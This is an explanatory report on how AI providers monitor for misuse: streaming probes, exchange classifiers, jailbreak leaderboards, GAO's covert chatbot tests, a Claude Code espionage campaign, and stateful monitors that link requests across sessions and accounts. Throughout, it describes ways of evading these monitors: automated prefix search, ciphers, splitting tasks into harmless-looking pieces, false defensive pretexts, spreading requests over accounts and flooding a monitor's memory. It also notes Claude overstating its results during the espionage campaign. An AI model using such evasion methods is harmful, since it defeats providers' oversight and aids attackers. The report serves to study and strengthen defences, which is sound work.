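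For example, a harmful exchange might open with 90 harmless tokens that each have a smoothed score of −4 and end with ten harmful tokens that each have a score of 2. Each harmful token then gets about 400 times ($e^{6}$) the weight of a harmless one. The harmless tokens make up 90% of the text but only about 2% of the weight, so the probe can keep scoring them as harmless with almost no penalty.

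In a harmless exchange, the same weights penalize false alarms. If 99 tokens score −4 and one scores 2, that one token gets 80% of the weight, so its wrong prediction accounts for most of the loss.

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had not used for training. The probe did almost as well as the larger external classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Dropping either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse. The test cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so it gives no evidence about harm that begins later.

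The probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two external classifiers. In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier. The system then decides on a weighted sum of the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on this version. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

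### How much the small counts can show

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the 2025 design.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
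| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Anthropic reports the counts and rates without intervals. The intervals in the last column are the standard ones for rare, independent events, and all four overlap. If the 2025 design and the final system had the same true rate, a split at least as favourable to the final system as 13 to 1 would occur about 15% of the time. One more discovery would have raised the final system's rate to 0.0101, above the rates of both the cascade and the exchange classifier.

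The evidence is somewhat better for reading the prompt and answer together, which all three later systems do. Across the three, testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if nothing had improved. But queries aren't independent, since one person may send thousands while refining a single attack, so the true uncertainty is larger than these figures indicate.

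The conditions also changed between tests. The systems guarded different Claude models. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, which should have helped them. It also stopped charging their queries against a fixed credit, which may have led them to send more queries per discovery and so lowered the measured rate.

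The drop in computation is much better established than the drop in vulnerabilities, because Anthropic can measure computation directly. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% with the original 2025 classifiers to 0.05%. Its later version of the 2025 design already had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of that drop came before the exchange classifier and the probe. The cascade without a probe had the lowest refusal rate of the four systems.

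Anthropic also found during this work that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, as the extra 128 tokens did in 2025. It recommends testing the complete system, because even a perfect classifier doesn't help if the system fails to stop the text it flags.

### What evasion costs the evader

Getting past a classifier may make the model's answers worse, because the model may have to reassemble a request or write in code as well as answer the question. Anthropic measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one known attack and 32.3% under another. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

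To a provider, this looks like a second line of defence, because a user who gets past the monitor may receive instructions that don't work. Anthropic is only partly reassured, because the two attacks reduce answer quality by such different amounts, which suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces it even less.

Later results support this. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of them used ciphers. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined user would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%.

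Much of the difference came from how well the models decoded disguised questions. The small model often failed, whereas larger models decoded the questions and had enough capacity left to answer them. Disguising a question therefore harms the answer less as models improve, even if the disguise stays the same.

The loss remained greater on multi-step reasoning questions than on recall questions. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may therefore still reduce performance on long projects, though multiple-choice scores are only a rough guide to whether someone could carry out harmful instructions.

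The evasion that reduced accuracy least in the study was an automated search for text to put before a question. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the guarded model. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%, and versions of the attack that were more effective against the classifier didn't reduce accuracy any further. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that providers shouldn't rely on evasion making a model less capable when they argue that the model is safe.

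These results also make Anthropic's bounty results less reassuring. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says this was the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The search triggers many flags before it succeeds, so UK AISI recommends adding monitoring across many requests.

### Google DeepMind's probes for long prompts

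Google DeepMind developed probes for a different task, detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to identify because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and both resemble ordinary programming requests. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The probes in the study read only prompts, so the results don't show how well they would stop an answer partway through. But the researchers examined the effect of a long stretch of harmless text much more thoroughly than the streaming benchmarks did.

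The researchers hid harmful requests before, between or after large amounts of program code. Harmless prompts built in the same way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these long attacks, compared with 14% of short ones. Training on long prompts fixed this for a more complex probe but made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers therefore looked for a design that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

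One design, MultiMax, uses several learned detectors and adds up the highest score that each gives to any token:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\; v_h^{T} y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is a processed version of the activations at token $j$, and $v_h$ contains the learned weights of detector $h$. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but taking the maximum causes more false alarms on long prompts. As a compromise, the researchers prefer a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

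*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports these error rates, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the text of the prompt, for comparison:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
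| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The moving average looks strong if false alarms are ignored, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, in addition to the long prompts. The row isn't a test of Anthropic's deployed probe, which smooths its scores in the same way but reads every layer and was trained with the weighted loss. Google's version read one layer and was trained with a plain average.

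The ten-token window largely solves the problem of length but helps much less against disguised attacks. With this window, the probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The researchers call this test adaptive, but the other model rewrote each attack only once, without feedback from the probe. They also tried repeated rewriting with feedback and found it no more effective. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

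Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe classifies a prompt on its own when its score is very high or very low, and sends the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Letting the probe block a prompt by itself saves computation, but nothing then corrects its most confident mistakes.

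Because attacks are rare, the researchers chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Even so, the preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. This is 14 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, though the two figures come from different subjects and traffic.

### Four providers under the same attacks

Anthropic and Google tested their own systems in different ways, so readers can't use their results to rank providers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies with the same attacks in June and July 2026. The researchers work mainly at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them public, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose.

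The attacks covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each attack was first tested on eight questions in each domain, and those that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new ones. Attacks that passed this second round were tested on all 72 questions in the domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
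|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The differences between providers are far too large to be due to chance. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain. F5 Labs (2026) found a similar spread in its own security scores that July, from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3, although the performance of leading models varied much less.

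Finding no working attacks in a sample of 1,000 random combinations does not rule them out. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 working attacks. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound based on this kind of reasoning, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that holding up in these tests does not guarantee safety.

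The counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low. The language model that graded the answers missed 23.6% of the successes that human reviewers identified in a sample of 600. If that rate applied throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of questions would score about 69% and fail the 75% test. False successes were much rarer, at 2.3%. The grading checked whether an answer was specific and relevant but not whether it was correct.

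Timm and colleagues also did not test the attacks that caused Anthropic the most trouble. They used only fixed prompts, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, and never changed an attack in response to a refusal. Their test therefore excluded the automated search that got past Anthropic's classifier and misuse spread over many accounts.

The comparison measures each provider's whole defence through its public interface, so it doesn't separate a model's own refusals from blocking by its monitors. A model that refuses nearly every attack can score zero even with a weak monitor. That score would be little help in predicting what happens if the model itself tries to get text past the monitor, because its refusals would then be no protection. The red-teamers in Anthropic's tests could change only the prompt, whereas training can change the activations that a probe reads.

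## Government tests and misuse reports

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling the companies that run them. Unlike commissioned red-teamers, GAO's investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts, so they faced the same defences as any other user and risked losing their accounts. The other main evidence from real use comes from reports that providers publish on some of the misuse they catch.

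### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO used usage statistics to choose the four most popular platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D, without revealing which was which.

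Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms, and then adapted their requests to each platform's answers. A test ended when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

Every platform produced such information in less than 12 hours, though GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Every platform's safeguards also refused a request, removed information or suspended the account at some point. The investigators got around the safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common but did not publish.

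Because the prewritten prompts failed, a test that never changes an attack in response to a refusal would have made all four platforms look secure. FAR.AI's leaderboard is a test of this kind.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tested each platform only once. If each test had a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed about 6% of the time, so four successes don't establish that such attempts nearly always work. Readers couldn't use the results to rank the companies either, even if they knew which letter stood for which company, because no platform was tested on both scenarios.

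### Whether the plans would have worked

GAO had people, rather than a language model, check whether the plans were feasible. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, looked for the suggested materials, and visited suggested locations. They did not build or attack anything, and Brinsa notes that they couldn't verify every step.

GAO counted information as viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it, even though the attack might still fail because of weather, traffic or the police. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

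The plans also contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls at the site. An attacker would have had to notice and correct such errors, but GAO still judged the information viable on all four platforms.

None of the information was new, but according to the summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours, when this would otherwise take weeks or months. If a plan consists largely of public facts, a monitor that looks for dangerous facts may find little to flag in any one answer.

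### Three answers out of 325

In a letter to GAO cited by Brinsa, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or about 0.9%, did not meet its current policy. The investigators still obtained information from ChatGPT that GAO judged viable.

Those three responses may have contained the essential information. In that case, a good monitor could have prevented the harm by judging one response at a time, and the low failure rate understates how much damage three responses can do. Alternatively, the useful information may have been spread over many responses that each complied with the policy, so even a perfect check on single responses would have let most of it through. The count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

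OpenAI and GAO also applied different standards. OpenAI checked whether each response complied with its policy, while GAO asked whether a person could act on everything the platform had provided. An answer about a public event or an ordinary purchase can comply with a reasonable policy and still supply part of a plan.

A low failure rate also gives little protection against someone who keeps asking. If failures were random, the provider would have to reduce them to about one answer in 6,300 to keep the chance of at least one failure in 325 answers to 5%.

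Kevin Walsh, who directs IT and cybersecurity audits at GAO, described a similar case involving a company he didn't name. According to FedScoop, the company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and told the office that a third got benign answers, a third got refusals, and a third got redirections towards something less harmful. The company may well have been OpenAI, since the totals are close and three bad answers wouldn't show up in such round figures.

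The unidentified company's platform refused or redirected the investigators roughly 200 times. A novelist or student asking about attacks might get a few refusals, but hardly anyone with an innocent purpose would get a hundred. Many of the refusals may have had the same cause, but a provider whose monitors counted refusals for each account could still have stopped this user, or asked a person to review the account, well before the 300th prompt.

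According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after their tests, when the investigators already had the text. GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

Walsh argued that current technology cannot work out the motive behind a question. He may be right about a single question, since a toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same words. But the 200 or so refusals and redirections suggest that the platform often detected something wrong, yet it kept answering the same person.

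### What the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test. In letters that Mascaro quotes, Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. It also objected to GAO's comparison of the models, as FedScoop reports, and said it layers its protections because it assumes any one of them can fail. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request.

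On each platform the information got through all the layers, although layering is a sensible design. Like FAR.AI's comparison, GAO's test covered each provider's whole defence, so it doesn't show how well streaming monitors worked. GAO does not say which safeguards were streaming monitors, and a company may remove information while the model is writing or later. Some monitors may also not have been set up to detect this material. Anthropic's 2025 classifier tests, for example, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which neither of GAO's scenarios involved.

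The companies' claims of improvement are plausible because all four have released new models since the spring. GAO's results can't confirm or refute these claims, but repeating the test on current products could. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, has promised that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks.

### An espionage campaign in ordinary-looking pieces

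GAO's investigators were only posing as attackers, but in November 2025 Anthropic described a real operation by a group that it believed, with high confidence, was backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations around the world, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

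The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude without explaining the overall purpose. They also told Claude it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. Each task resembled something an authorised security tester might routinely do, but it was a crime because the owner of the target system had not agreed to it.

An exchange classifier doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The conversation contained a false explanation instead of instructions for a code, so a classifier that processed more of the conversation would only have received more of that explanation.

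Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. It attributed the detection to the sustained nature of the attack, so the evidence came from the pattern of use rather than from one revealing request. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities.

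Combining the evidence exposed the campaign only after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic later said it had expanded its detection, developed better classifiers for this kind of activity, and begun prototyping systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

The attackers also had to check what Claude reported, because it sometimes overstated its results or claimed to have login details that didn't work. Like the mistakes in the plans that GAO collected, these errors slowed the work down but didn't make it useless.

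Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Some security researchers criticised the company for not publishing technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, which other defenders could have used to check Anthropic's claims and search their own networks.

### What providers report catching

Providers' reports from 2026 describe other misuse that is hard to recognise from a single answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) presents three case studies on scams, four on covert influence operations, and one on what OpenAI calls virtual targeting. A romance scam message can look just like an affectionate message between two people who know each other, and a post written for an influence operation can look like anyone's political opinion. The harm comes from who sends the text, to whom, and under what false identity,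 and a monitor cannot determine any of these from the words.

One of these cases shows how a user's other requests can supply the missing context. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Editing a report is usually innocuous, but these reports described what the user's organisation was doing. From this and other evidence, OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was running a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

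OpenAI would have learned much less from the refusal alone, because it concerned only one proposed campaign, while the status reports described work on many. A provider that kept only the conversations its monitor had stopped could therefore lose the most useful evidence about the person behind them, though keeping the rest reduces users' privacy.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described users in Yemen who had tried to build missiles with its model's help. ABC News reports that they did not succeed. The public also learns of some misuse through criminal investigations. The same ABC News article mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings.

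Readers can't calculate a monitor's recall from these reports, because nobody knows how much misuse the providers missed. If a provider published 40 cases, its recall would be 80% with 50 cases in total, but 1% with 4,000. An increase in reported cases from one year to the next could mean more misuse or better detection.

The cases that providers catch are also unlikely to be typical of the ones they miss. The espionage group made thousands of requests, and the user in OpenAI's case submitted the operation's own documents. Someone who asks a few careful questions a month from several accounts leaves much less evidence and is probably much less likely to appear in a threat report.

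## Simulations of misuse spread over sessions and accounts

When a user splits a harmful project across several conversations, even an accurate monitor that reads them one at a time lacks the evidence to detect it. Suppose a project needs four pieces of information. Each month, 1,000 users ask about each piece for ordinary reasons, and one other user asks about all four for the project. Of the 1,001 users who ask about any one piece, 1,000 are harmless, so refusing a request for it would almost always be wrong.

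The combination is much more informative. If harmless users asked about the four pieces independently, there would be a one-in-a-million chance that any of them asked about all four. But people's interests overlap. If a tenth of the users who ask about the first piece also ask about the second, a tenth of those also ask about the third, and a tenth of those also ask about the fourth, one harmless user will ask about all four, and a monitor that flags the combination will be wrong half the time.

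Stateful monitoring evaluates each request together with earlier ones, so it can detect such combinations. To do this, it has to store requests and determine which ones belong together. Most published measurements come from simulations, because nobody knows how much misuse real traffic contains.

### Remembering one user's most suspicious requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) assumes that the attacker has two models, a weak one without safeguards and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The defender can link everything sent from one account and tries to flag that account before the attacker finishes the task. The attacker's gain is the share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help, minus the share that the weak model completes alone.

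Existing test questions couldn't measure this gain or the defences against it. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset without refusing, which left a defender nothing to detect. The researchers generated thousands of new questions and kept those that weak models got wrong, that guarded models refused, and that several strong models gave the same answer to when they did not refuse. About 1% passed, leaving 50 questions on biology, plus 15 on cybersecurity. Dividing the biology questions into harmless-looking requests raised the share that GPT-5 helped answer correctly from 1% to about half.

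A safety classifier that read one request at a time ranked a harmful fragment above a harmless one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on jailbreaks, at 71%. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 76% for fragments and 89% for jailbreaks.

One remedy is to classify a user's most recent requests together. This worked when about half of them were harmful, but enough harmless requests could push the harmful ones out of the classifier's limited input. An alternative is to keep the 30 requests that scored highest individually, regardless of age, and classify them as a group. When a large general-purpose model judged the group, it had an 86% chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one, compared with 71% when it judged single requests. The smaller, specially trained classifier improved only from 76% to 79%, so keeping past requests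 seems to help mainly when the classifier can reason about how they fit together.

At a recall of 90%, with one harmful request in every 4,000, 17% of the flags on users were right, compared with almost none of the flags on single requests. Still, more than four in five flags on users were wrong at every level of dilution tested. The paper lists these shares of wrong flags as false positive rates, but they don't show what proportion of harmless users the monitor would flag. The proposed defence denies a flagged user's later requests, so a wrong flag harms the user more than interrupting a single answer would.

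Harmful fragments also enter the buffer only if they score a little higher than the user's other requests. An attacker with several accounts would have a separate buffer for each. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that opening accounts takes time and payment methods, that switching between them may look unusual, and that providers could make disposable accounts harder to obtain.

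### Comparing requests from different accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups requests by content instead of by account. They cite the 2025 espionage campaign as misuse that an investigator could recognise only by combining separate sessions. In their simulation, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation but only 20% of attacks spread over several accounts.

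Their monitor processes each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the request with its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, $e_t$, which is similar for texts with similar content.
3. The system compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of each existing cluster of requests and chooses the closest, $j^* = \arg\max_j \, e_t \cdot c_j$. If even that cluster is too different, the request starts a new one. Otherwise it joins the cluster and shifts the centre slightly.
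4. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious requests, without duplicates. The system adds up the $k$ highest scores on the list.
5. If the sum passes a threshold and enough of the requests also exceed a minimum score, a second model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to refuse it. A single request with a high score can also trigger this review.

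In an invented example, $k$ is 4, the threshold for the sum is 1.8, the minimum score is 0.4, and the threshold for a single request is 0.8. Four accounts send related requests that score 0.45, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.55. None would trigger a review alone, but their sum is 1.90, so the fourth request goes to the second model. If the cluster also contained 1,000 harmless requests scoring 0.05 each, the sum of the top four would stay the same, but the cluster's average would be only about 0.05. Unlike in a sequential test, harmless requests here don't offset suspicious ones.

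Clustering also makes the search fast enough for live traffic. The monitor compares each new request with the cluster centres, which are far fewer than the stored conversations. Comparing it with every conversation would take longer as the store grew, and regrouping them all each time would take far longer still. In the simulations, about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay, and the slowest 1% had to wait for the second model. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of clusters, so a large service would still have to choose what to discard, as network monitors do when they reassemble traffic.

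### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers inserted simulated attacks into records of harmless coding agents and web chats, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They used 50 attack tasks, all security exercises that the test policy treated as forbidden, and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. A campaign, meaning all the requests that serve one attack, counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

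| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The standard monitor caught far more here than the 20% in the earlier experiment, but the figures aren't comparable because the two tests used different set-ups. In the heavier traffic, at the setting that caught 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor detected an attack after 25.4 harmful steps. This was about 30% earlier than a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns, which needed 37.2 steps. Part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns, because this measure counts missed campaigns at their full length.

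Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the settings have different false positive rates. The gap in recall is 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and about 11 in the heavier. Narrowing is still plausible, because if one harmless request in 1,000 scores above the minimum, a cluster of 300 requests will usually contain none, while a cluster of 30,000 will contain about 30. These high-scoring harmless requests can displace real fragments from the top of the list and repeatedly trigger reviews.

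The false positive rates are a larger obstacle to using this monitor on all traffic. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, the monitor would cause a refusal in about 400 of the harmless ones even at the 1.47% setting. The 1.47% rate is nearly 30 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final classifier system on real traffic, although the subjects and policies differ. Harmful conversations are also probably much rarer than one in 100 on most services. Brown and colleagues say the monitor works best when the defender can first filter the traffic.

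### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, producing more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, start new sessions, and reset the monitor's memory. A real attacker would usually have none of this information, so the test was demanding in that respect.

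The red-teamers found two main failures. Changes in vocabulary could scatter one campaign over neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, the researchers had the monitor consult several related clusters, remove duplicates, and give the second model only the most suspicious entries.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not built to do. People who develop a jailbreak tend to try many similar variants, often under new user IDs. As related activity accumulated across sessions, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then stopped rising. The monitor caught 82% of 644 sessions in which red-teamers tried to mislead the second model through the text it had to read, and all 29 sessions that divided a task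 within one conversation.

The monitor depends on related requests resembling each other to some degree. Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who works hard to disguise each part can still hide evidence and complete some of the work. The red-team results also don't show how well the monitor would handle an attacker who makes only a few requests over several months.

### Recording what a user has obtained

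*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records what a user has gained from the assistant's answers, whereas the monitors described so far record suspicious requests. An expert first lists the components that a type of harmful project requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The system never scores the user's stated reasons, because they are easy to invent.

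Suppose a project has four components. A user's first session provides the first component, the second session provides none, and the third provides the second and third components:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The inventory has a 1 wherever any session has a 1. This operation is called a bitwise OR, so for session records $v_1, v_2, \dots$ the inventory is

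$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor v_3 \lor \dots$$

Here 1000, 0000 and 0110 combine to 1110, so the user has three of the four components. A provider that flags users at 75% would flag this user, but one that waits for the complete set would not. Repeating the first or second session any number of times would not change the inventory.

Isak and Dressman tested two harmful projects on nine models, counting an attempt as successful if it produced at least half the required components. The average success rate was 18.7% when the attacker asked for everything in one turn, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% over several sessions. But dividing the work made little difference for at least two of the models.

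They then compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. The other selected the 20 messages that most resembled descriptions of harmful components and judged them together, much like the buffer in the 2025 benchmark.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
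| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision follows from its other two scores. Most of its improvement over the first detector comes simply from looking across sessions. Magnet leads the second detector by only three points of recall, or roughly five scenarios if half of the 336 were harmful.

Isak and Dressman argue that selecting a few messages is the weaker design because an attacker can flood the memory. When they copied one session's messages 25 times, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the 20-message detector and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. But with 5 to 15 copies, the 20-message detector did about as well as Magnet or better, and it fell behind only once there were enough copies to fill all 20 places. Adding harmless sessions instead of copies had little effect on any of the detectors, so the evidence against selecting messages applies to flooding with duplicates, not to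 dilution in general.

An inventory that never deletes marks also accumulates mistakes. Suppose the language model wrongly marks each of four components as present in 1% of harmless sessions, independently. After 100 such sessions, each component has a 63% chance of being marked, and the user has a 53% chance of appearing to have at least three. Even correct marks can mislead, because a web developer may legitimately produce many of the components a fraudster needs. Letting old marks expire would reduce these errors but would help patient attackers.

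Magnet assumes that the attacker uses one account and doesn't adapt to the detector. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses, but they did not test this. The expert list is also limited to projects that somebody has already broken into components, and a list detailed enough to recognise every project would be long and expensive to maintain.

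### Whether the alarm comes at the right moment

A monitor that identifies misuse may do so only after the harm has occurred, or may interrupt the user long before it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures this timing for 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated conversations. Each record covers one conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a monitor can link sessions or accounts. It does include tasks that a user splits into several requests, sometimes with harmless requests in between, and attacks in which an outside tool gives an agent harmful instructions.

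The researchers marked a "harm window" in each harmful conversation. The window began when the agent first committed to a harmful action and ended when the agent carried out the overall goal. A monitor got credit only if its first flag fell inside the window.

On the divided tasks, most monitors caught 78% to 96% of harmful conversations when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless ones. But the first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of harmful conversations, depending on the monitor, and in 33% to 50% for monitors that judged the agent's actions. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. However, 20 of the 21 early flags that the researchers examined came after harmful content.

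An early flag can be useful to a provider with a stateful monitor. If preparation already looks suspicious, the provider might log it and wait. Refusing the request immediately could interrupt harmless work and would show an attacker which step attracted attention. A provider could therefore set a low threshold for logging a request and a higher one for refusing it.

The benchmark also included conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. Pramod and colleagues count such flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. But repeated refusals can be useful evidence for a monitor that tracks an account over time, as they could have been in GAO's test. Such a monitor could reasonably record a refusal without counting it as another harmful act.

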